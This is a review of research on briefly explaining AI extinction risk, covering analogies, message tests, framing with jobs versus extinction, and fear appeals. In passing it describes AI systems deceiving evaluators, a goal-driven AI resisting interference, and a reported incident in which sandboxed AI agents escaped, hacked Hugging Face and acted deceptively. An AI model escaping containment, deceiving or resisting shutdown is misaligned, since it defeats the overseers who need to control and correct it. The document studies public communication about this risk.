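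The comparison with other species also leaves things out. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do, because people are more intelligent. This conveys that being outsmarted is dangerous even when the smarter party means no harm. But humans evolved with their own appetites and weren't bred to be useful to chimpanzees, whereas companies build AI to be useful and withdraw products that aren't. A sceptic can add that intelligence alone didn't put humans on top, since one clever person in a forest without tools is little threat to anyone. AI Impacts tested a version of this comparison as one of eleven arguments, and it raised people's estimates of the risk less than an argument about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. However, only about 45 of the 500 people in the main poll saw each argument, so the ranking is weak evidence.

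If you play chess against a far better opponent, you can't say which move will beat you, or you would avoid it, but you can be confident that you'll lose. This comparison answers listeners who demand to know exactly how AI would take over. Since everyone knows that a chess program neither hates its opponents nor feels anything, it also guards against the wrong guesses that AI must hate people or have feelings to be dangerous. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, use a similar comparison when they ask whether people who already lose games to AI will also lose out if it becomes as skilled in the real world.

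Chess has fixed rules, though, and the two sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster who gives up the queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur, and humans start with material advantages over AI, such as owning the power stations. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a more general version of this counterargument, that there are many forms of power and it's unclear that being more competent would outweigh all the others. Because this serious objection applies to the argument itself rather than to a flaw in the comparison, chess is probably the safest of the four common analogies when time is short.

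The tiger cub comparison suits listeners who think AI isn't a threat yet, as more than a fifth of the objectors to the 2023 statement did. A cub is harmless and charming, but its owner should plan for the adult before it is fully grown. The drawback is that a tiger has hunger and hunting instincts, and the speaker should be trying to stop listeners from imagining AI as that kind of creature. The comparison also suggests that everyone knows how the animal will turn out, when the worry about AI is that nobody does. Sceptics can reply that zoos keep tigers safely, or that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore be better placed to grasp human goals and values, a possibility that Kestin raised at the Harvard event described below. Others accept the comparison but dispute how fast the cub is growing. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher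 calls the risk "absolutely real" but distant enough that work on both capability and safety should simply continue.

None of these four comparisons explains training. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, came up with one that does, and Noah Wilson adapted it for a study of short explainers. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some only want to please, and some are after the money, but they all do well in an interview with the child. Engineers who choose a system by how it performs have the same problem if they can't see why it performs well. The story takes longer to tell, and because some of the candidates are schemers, listeners may still picture AI as a villain. A sceptic would point out that engineers, unlike the child, can test a system many thousands of times and partly inspect how it works.

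### What experiments on length and wording have measured

Several studies have varied the length or wording of short texts about AI. They mostly measured concern, and none reports asking people to explain the argument about loss of control afterwards. So the studies are better evidence about how people react to a text than about what they understand from it.

The Clearer Thinking study, which found little connection between politics and concern about AI, also included an experiment on length. According to Travis M. in *Study Report*, the researchers randomly assigned 200 Americans to read one-sentence definitions of sixteen worries about AI and 203 others to read the same definitions followed by longer descriptions with examples. The 28-word definition of superintelligence mentioned an AI that surpasses humans and shapes civilization in possibly harmful ways. The longer description, at more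 than 300 words, gave the example of a system told to make as much money as possible, which would have reason to stop anyone from interfering.

People who read the longer texts were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over all sixteen worries, and the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had settled views, may have been too worried to become much more so, or may base their concern on values as much as on facts. Three-quarters of participants reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. The average also covers topics such as deepfakes and low-quality AI content, which can be explained well in one sentence.

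This experiment measured only concern, and shortening the explanation may reduce concern a little but understanding a great deal. The 28-word definition of superintelligence doesn't explain why such a system would do harm, while the long description does. Two people who read different versions could give the same rating for concern, but only the one who read the long description would be able to answer the question about the off switch.

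Wilson's pilot had a much weaker design but produced much more dramatic figures. He gave 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four explainers that took about three minutes to read. One reported what experts think, one explained how AI pursues goals literally, one told the story of the eight-year-old heir, and one described a gradual loss of control over some years. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation.

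Wilson's data can't support his conclusion that brief explanations definitely shift opinion. He didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand. Like the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, his pilot had no comparison group and made the hoped-for answer easy to guess. The "moderate" effect size he reports for concern (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) measures how far the four texts differed from each other, not how much reading any of them changed people. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant for concern (*p* = .179) or regulation (*p* = .400). The story of gradual loss of control did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, which may be worth testing with more people.

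AI Impacts did ask people to estimate the risk both before and after seeing its arguments, and it found a much smaller effect. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the 2023 statement. One reader of the results suggested that people who had started with a higher figure may have moved toward the chance of extinction that the text attributed to experts, which was around 5%.

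The same polls are relevant to whether a speaker can leave out objections. In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When it removed the objections, estimates rose overall. The first round was small. Its lists also gave no replies to the objections, so the polls don't show what happens when a speaker raises an objection and answers it.

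A Harvard event in March 2026 provides a little evidence on how mentioning disagreement affects an audience. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections and questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience had its turn. Among 89 people who answered a survey before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence rose from 93% to 96%, but it started too high to rise much. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They had also listened for an hour. Still, the objections did not reverse the effect, and a brief mention of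 disagreement may weaken a speaker's message less than the AI Impacts result suggests.

A study led by Tabi Ward varied how concrete a text was. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about a harm such as a deepfake, a biased facial recognition system, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it more. The difference was statistically significant but small (*b* = −.06, *p* = .016, where the minus sign means less concern after the statistics). People found the single-victim stories more vivid, which seemed to account for the whole difference, although one figure caption states the result the wrong way round.

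The most compelling story in the study was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was also the only invented story, so a harm doesn't need to have happened for people to find it vivid. But a nerve agent normally involves a person who wants to use it, and stories with a victim tend to have a culprit. Listeners may end up more worried without better understanding how AI could be dangerous when there is no culprit. A commenter on the study said that concern is a good measure of success only if people have also understood something true. Speakers can instead make the mechanism concrete. For example, they can describe an AI that hires someone online to keep its servers running, which is easy to picture and involves no one who means any harm.

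Verbs such as "think", "want" and "decide" might also suggest to readers that the machine is conscious. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested human-like language of this kind on Americans recruited online. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend videos and products. Each topic had one version with human-like wording and one without. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

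The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared changes on thirteen measures, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. With the two technologies combined, the results on twelve measures favored no meaningful effect, and the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading. They also didn't ask whether people thought AI was conscious or hostile, which matters most here. Saying that an AI "wants" something probably does little damage, but "is aiming at" is nearly as short and less likely to suggest that the AI is conscious or hostile.

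The other 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers included this "Doomsday" condition to check that a single reading session could change views at all. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favorably, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the evidence for that change was weaker, with a factor of about 37. This part of the study had no comparison group, and the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain some of the fall in confidence. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

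The 97 participants came away with a darker view of AI in general, but it is unclear whether their views changed at all on the danger the five steps are meant to explain, that humans could lose control of it. The questions about losing control changed between the two surveys, and 97 people may be too few to show a modest shift. But all of them had passed a comprehension test on several pages of explicit warnings, which takes more attention than anyone can expect a one-minute message to get.

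## Should a brief message open with extinction or with familiar harms?

Listeners judge what a one-minute message is about from its first sentence. If the speaker opens with layoffs, they may still think the subject was work when the message ends. Opening with human extinction names the real worry, but listeners may dismiss it as nonsense. People who agree about the danger disagree about which problem is worse, so some want to begin with harms the public already cares about, while others think that anyone who fears extinction should say so.

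### The test that put jobs first

The best-known evidence for opening with familiar harms comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

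The method was best-worst scoring, also known as MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each participant saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Forced choices have an advantage over ratings because many people will rate everything four out of five if they don't have to choose.

The simplest way to score the answers is to count how often people pick a message as best, subtract how often they pick it as worst, and divide by how often they saw it. Suppose three people each see the same four messages once:

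| | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Children | Extinction |
| Carla | Extinction | Weapons |

Jobs and children each score +1/3. Weapons and extinction each score −1/3, with extinction getting one "best" and two "worsts". The four scores add up to zero, as they always do when people see every message equally often, so some message has to score below average even if all of them are excellent. Suppose Ana and Ben would do nothing about any of these issues, but Carla would call her senator about extinction. The extinction message would then be the only one that leads to a call, even though it tied for last.

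Best-worst scoring ranks messages against each other but can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose between sentences. Each message also stood alone, so the test can't show what happens when a speaker opens with jobs and then moves on to extinction, as many campaigners want to do.

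Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, so three other sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse than the ones tested. One line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. In the more detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues call it the weakest theme across all demographics.

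In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and respond by retraining instead of acting politically.

Of the four researchers, two work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do worse. But they are promoting a strategy that the result supports.

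A British trial with a stronger design supports the same conclusion. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 randomized trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Extinction was the least mobilizing harm, scoring 14 out of 100. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned for eight groups. If the trial kept to that, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a sizable difference. The proposal's main caution was that messages that work in a controlled setting may not get anyone to act outside it.

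Jobs may not be the leading worry everywhere. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a communications consultancy's report on British opinion, found that a category covering safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried both politicians and the public more than jobs did. The finding deserves some caution because the report is meant to help the technology industry make its case, and fraud could account for most of the worry in that category. Still, a speaker in Britain shouldn't assume that unemployment is the listener's main concern.

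### Why extinction might score badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One is terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become defensive. The other two are about how people judge growth and how they take in information about themselves.

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. If something doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and ends up 512 times as large. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by the amount it grew in the first four months will expect it to be ten times as large. Well-educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, this bias makes it hard for the public to believe that AI systems could improve their own successors faster and faster, so warnings based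 on that scenario feel unrealistic.

This could well explain why people doubt that the danger is near. It is a less convincing explanation of the test results, because the argument that people might lose control of a very capable system doesn't depend on how quickly anyone builds it. Warnings about jobs scored highest, although the same bias should weaken them too. To believe that AI will soon replace most workers, a listener has to expect rapid progress.

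The other explanation is the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Parents can picture losing a child and workers can picture losing a job, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This fits the polls in which people ranked AI low because it seemed remote from daily life. But the effect is about memory, which the test didn't measure. Messages about children did well among people without children, who ranked that theme second, and especially well among people over 65 whose children had grown up. Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but only about a quarter of workers worry about losing their own to technology. Much of the appeal of both winning themes seems to come from concern for other people.

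Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a historical counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, a frightening possibility doesn't have to resemble the listener's own life, and it may be enough that something like it has happened to somebody.

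Trippenbach and colleagues also cite data on internet searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 statement and a summit on AI safety that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This is suggestive, but people also search for whatever is in the news, and few of those who worry about AI killing everyone would type the words "AI extinction". The researchers acknowledge that searches are a limited measure, and that they inferred their psychological explanations from research on other subjects, with no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI.

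In various polls, around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. By that measure, the three worries are about equally common. But extinction ranks lower when people have to choose between worries. This could be because they find it remote or depressing, or because they think it is less likely.

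### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. If they are right, a speaker who opens with extinction does damage even when the message persuades the audience.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments in 2024. Two used only Americans, and the third was split between Americans and Britons. They preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject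 but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effects are modest, but they came from a few headlines, about as much as a speaker can say in a minute. The experiments showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms, by 0.18 points.

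In the second experiment, however, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop, and ratings were 0.11 points higher among those who saw the extinction headlines. The earlier drop was most likely due to chance, though a small effect in some circumstances remains possible. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

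Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, publicly responded that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also worried that groups campaigning on the two kinds of harm would get in each other's way, but he no longer thought the record supported that worry.

The findings of Hoes and Gilardi and those of Trippenbach and colleagues can both be right. A message about extinction can raise concern about extinction, and people can still prefer a message about jobs when they have to pick one. The experiments also found that people rated catastrophe as much less likely than present harms but rated the impact of the two about the same. As the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, this means people find extinction less probable, not that they are less concerned about it. The similar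 ratings for impact are still odd. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would matter about as much as more misinformation has probably not pictured it, and reading five headlines did little to help them picture it.

A reader of that essay noticed a gap that matters more for the choice of opening. The published conclusion is that talking about extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. It doesn't follow that talking about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact, and a speaker who opens with jobs needs that to be true.

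### A real incident in place of a warning

Engagious, an American research firm, tried combining the two approaches. In July and August 2026 it ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, using dial testing. Participants listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't, so researchers can see which sentences people disliked. The dial records immediate reactions, and researchers can't tell from it whether a point convinced people or they already agreed with it.

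Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that a speaker start with current problems (jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy), move on to emerging ones, and only then discuss the future. In that last part, the speaker first describes people using AI to cause catastrophe or gain control over others, then AI as a threat in its own right. The speaker then presents six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to turn AI off in a crisis.

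In the first round, in July, this order wasn't enough. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. In July the agents got out, hacked into Hugging Face and acted deceptively.

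Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified. This fits the example of *The Day After*. The listeners had no personal connection with Hugging Face, but they now had a real event to consider and no longer had to rely on a billionaire's word.

The evidence for this order is limited. The summary gives no sample size or scores, so readers can't tell how large "sizable" is or whether a few talkative people shaped the impression. The two rounds weren't a controlled comparison either. The second script also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanization that scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The groups met weeks apart, and the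 news may have changed the mood in between, although most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Engagious began with a hunch that this order would work, and it reports no group that heard the future dangers first.

Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which may help explain why Gallup found no rise in the number of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem. A speaker who tells the story may therefore be telling listeners something new, which is a good use of the first fifteen seconds.

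But the incident shows only that AI agents can escape from where their makers meant to keep them and do damage, not that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. A sceptic can say that a break-in at one company is far from extinction, and that an alarming small-scale failure is the sort of checkpoint that gives people time to act. The incident also led participants to bring up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. Engagious suggests that the script's own mention of Hollywood may have encouraged this. Whatever the cause, a listener who is thinking of *Terminator* is picturing a machine that hates people, and the speaker will have to correct that.

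The full order also takes too long. It contains five current problems, one incident, three future dangers and six policies. A one-minute message of about 150 words would have ten words for each, and none for explaining why anyone might lose control of an AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* describes another drawback of long lists. When a speaker gives five reasons to worry, a hostile listener can pick the weakest, refute it and ignore the other four. Many would pick data centers from this list, and the speaker could spend the rest of the conversation discussing electricity bills.

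### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks much of this caution defeats itself. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people who fear extinction to say so, loudly and often. Part of his argument is that listeners take social cues from the speaker, so they will treat the claim as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious concern that eminent scientists share.

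The choice is also a matter of honesty. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He said that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had toned down their message for someone who was already more alarmed than they had let themselves sound.

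Soares also thinks people can tell when a speaker is holding something back. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that an even milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a growing industry, because nobody who believed that everyone might die would respond by asking for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both views, so it doesn't show which is right.

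Soares's main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Famous people they e-mailed without an introduction mostly didn't answer, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. People who agree to read and then endorse a book about extinction are also very different from a stranger with a minute to spare. His essay also asks readers to preorder the book, so he had a direct interest in showing that bluntness works.

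The Harvard event at which he spoke is better evidence, because attendees gave their opinions before and after. Kestin and Soares found that people who had heard only a little about the danger raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. So an hour that began with a blunt claim didn't put off newcomers who had chosen to come. But nobody at Harvard heard a version that opened with jobs, so the event can't show which opening is better. Social pressure may have raised some answers, although the survey was anonymous.

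Blunt warnings can attract attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, went viral with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading AI companies since 2023. It reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly backed the claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That support from a senior colleague may have mattered as much as the bluntness. Going viral also shows only that a warning got attention, not that people believed it, since they can share a post because they find it ridiculous.

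One objection from commenters on Soares's essay was that it's a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. A listener who thinks disagreeing would look stupid won't ask "Why do you think that?", and the speaker loses the chance to answer. It is better to state the claim plainly and show that doubt is welcome, and Soares agrees. He uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, and he says a speaker can do this while telling a senator that the senator is free to disagree.

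The other objection was that talk of extinction can sound like a trick. People often hear that they should care about something very unlikely because it would be terrible, and they learn to ignore such claims. Soares replies that speakers who think the danger is substantial shouldn't argue from a tiny chance. That doesn't help speakers who think the risk is lower. Someone who puts it at 2% can't honestly call it the listener's most likely cause of death, but can say that the danger is serious and society is doing too little about it.

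### The trouble with opening on jobs

Soares's worry about sounding evasive applies most directly to a speaker who opens with job losses but whose real fear is extinction. Listeners who find this out may feel that the speaker used their concern about their livelihoods to draw them in.

Some opponents already make this accusation. In the spring of 2026 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organizations surveying the public to find whatever message would turn people against AI. He cited a large British study in which messages about extinction had largely failed and those about warfare and the environment had done better, and he told his readers to expect a flood of arguments on those subjects. He wrote that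 when someone argues against AI, he considers whether their position is consistent or whether they are just promoting whatever they think will sway people.

Ng is a party to this dispute. In the same letter he supports a federal proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, and he freely attributes motives to the other side. But message tests are public, and anyone who uses the results should assume that opponents have read them too. His complaint also doesn't apply to a speaker who actually cares about the opening subject. Many people worry about both unemployment and extinction, and they aren't baiting anyone by mentioning both.

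A more practical objection is that listeners may take the opening as the whole message. Someone persuaded that AI threatens jobs may support retraining or better unemployment pay, and neither would restrain a system that nobody controls. The reader of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* who noticed the gap in the research on distraction argued that people who think the real problem is a present harm will look for a clever fix for it and let companies keep building as long as their systems don't show that fault.

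Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, argue that pressure over everyday harms can produce rules that also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, much as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into an environmental movement. They admit that this is far from guaranteed and that campaigns could stall at parental controls and warning labels. A coalition formed around other grievances may also have aims of its own. Their example is the response to suicides linked to chatbots, where demands for testing make sense because a chatbot that harms a child is faulty. Job loss, the highest-scoring theme, may be the least likely to lead to rules about control, because an AI that replaces an accountant is working as intended and a safety test wouldn't catch anything.

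One experiment offers some support for the optimistic view. In May 2024, researchers had Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a control group read only a short definition. The article on risks was mostly about familiar harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. On scales from 1 to 7, it lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also made people slightly more cautious about AI in general. It raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and, by 0.31 points, agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI.

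The article combined many harms, so we can't tell which of them produced the effect. It also made readers slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, which a campaigner might not want. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because the survey dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. A one-minute talk would also have well under half as many words as the article. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who read a single sentence warning that AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity" favored developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence.

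Winning support for AI safety policies may not require an extinction argument. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported all six of its proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, and national polls show large majorities for safety standards. A speaker who only wants a signature in favor of testing AI systems can get it by talking about harms to children, without mentioning extinction. The drawback comes later, if the testing bill turns out to be costly or a company offers a milder one. Supporters who never heard about loss of control won't know what the milder version leaves out.

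A speaker can also begin with jobs and move on to the risk of losing control: "These companies want AI that can do any job. I do worry about the layoffs, but I worry more about whether anyone could control a system like that." This takes about eleven seconds and starts with a familiar harm without hiding the speaker's larger worry. The two worries are connected because a system able to replace people at all mental work might also be hard to control. None of these studies tested such a message, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

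The evidence favors jobs and children over extinction for recruiting a broad public to do something about AI. Extinction came last in two message tests in two countries, and nothing of similar quality contradicts them. The tests offer much less guidance on explaining why AI might escape control, because they didn't measure whether anyone understood the explanation. A speaker who wants to explain that danger should probably name it in the first two sentences, so that listeners don't mistake the subject, and use a real incident to give them a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. Speakers who care just as much about jobs can sincerely open with them, but will have less than a minute left for everything else.

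## Does frightening people help?

A speaker who names extinction in the first two sentences is making a fear appeal, which stresses a threat to change what people believe or do. On average, frightening messages work a little, though many campaigners worry that fear makes people stop listening. The evidence comes from about seventy years of psychological research, mostly on warnings about disease, smoking and dangerous driving. There are far fewer experiments on fear and AI.

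### Judging the threat, then the way out

An influential account of how people react to such messages is the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. People first judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no further attention. In 1988 the American government urged tens of millions of households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but people tended to assume that their own home was safer than average, and few responded.

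2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy, which is whether a proposed response would work and whether they could take part in it. When a message offers no response, they rely on what they already believe.

3. If they think they can cope, they try to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it, and the worse the threat looks, the keener they will be.

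4. If the threat seems greater than anything they could do about it, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

Witte uses the term "critical point" for the moment when people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear. Someone with moderate confidence in the recommended response will do more as the threat grows, until the situation suddenly looks hopeless and they give up. A speaker who keeps adding frightening details without giving any reason for confidence could therefore push a willing listener into avoidance.

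Many Americans seem to be at the first step with AI, since they see it as a danger to the country more than to themselves. Those who do take the danger seriously are in much the same position as people who fear nuclear accidents, an example Witte gives of high threat and low efficacy. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But people polled near two French nuclear power stations mostly wanted to hear about safety measures. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

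The model fits private dangers better than public ones. Witte lists angry protest, alongside denial, among the ways people living near a reactor might control their fear. But those people can't make the reactor safe themselves, so protesting may be the most practical thing they can do about the danger.

### What the experiments found

The main evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 127 earlier papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message while another saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behavior.

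The average effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an average person in the frightened group ended up closer to the message's advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Messages with a statement of efficacy had a larger effect (*d* = 0.43, or about 67%) than messages without one (*d* = 0.21, or about 58%).

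Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average and found none. Some individual studies had negative results, though, and a message that persuades most people can still drive a few away. An earlier study, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that people reacted most defensively, for example by avoiding the subject, when a message aroused strong fear but gave them little sense that they could do anything effective. So leaving out what people can do probably makes a message much less effective without usually making it backfire.

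The critical point did not appear either. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (*d* = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide enough that the true effect could be a modest gain or loss. But if the estimate is about right, a speaker who has already said that AI could kill everyone gains little by describing how it would happen.

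A smaller meta-analysis included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior, and it found just six. In those, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Six studies are few, but they are more relevant to a campaigner because most of the larger collection measured attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 papers, found that fear generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions, but only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. It tested a flipchart about tetanus with and without frightening material, and uptake was the same.

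Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish messages that say nothing about efficacy from those that cast doubt on whether the recommended response works or whether people can carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded only whether a message contained a reassuring statement of efficacy. Their finding that leaving out such a statement doesn't backfire therefore doesn't show that it's safe to tell people it's probably too late.

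### A danger nobody can avert alone

Most of these experiments were about health. The largest groups of samples in the meta-analysis dealt with preventing disease (51), smoking (40), HIV and other sexually transmitted infections (33), driving safety (27), cancer prevention (26), and alcohol and drugs (20). More than half of the samples consisted of university students. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, the category closest to AI. Their average effect was similar to the rest (*d* = 0.24), but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.02 to 0.45.

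A condom or a bicycle helmet protects the person who uses it, and researchers can show how well it works. AI is a harder case. A call to a legislator protects the voter only if it helps bring about a law, the law restrains the companies, and the restraint is enough. Listeners can doubt any of these steps, and nobody can show them a country that has already tried such a law on superintelligence.

But people do take part in things they can't accomplish alone, such as elections. Efficacy for AI probably depends less on believing you can stop it yourself than on believing that enough people could get it stopped and that you would be one of them. The fear experiments mostly didn't test that belief. In those experiments, fear worked better for actions people take once (*d* = 0.43) than for those they have to repeat (*d* = 0.21), which favors political requests such as making a phone call. But the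 two kinds of action came mostly from different studies, so something other than repetition could explain the difference.

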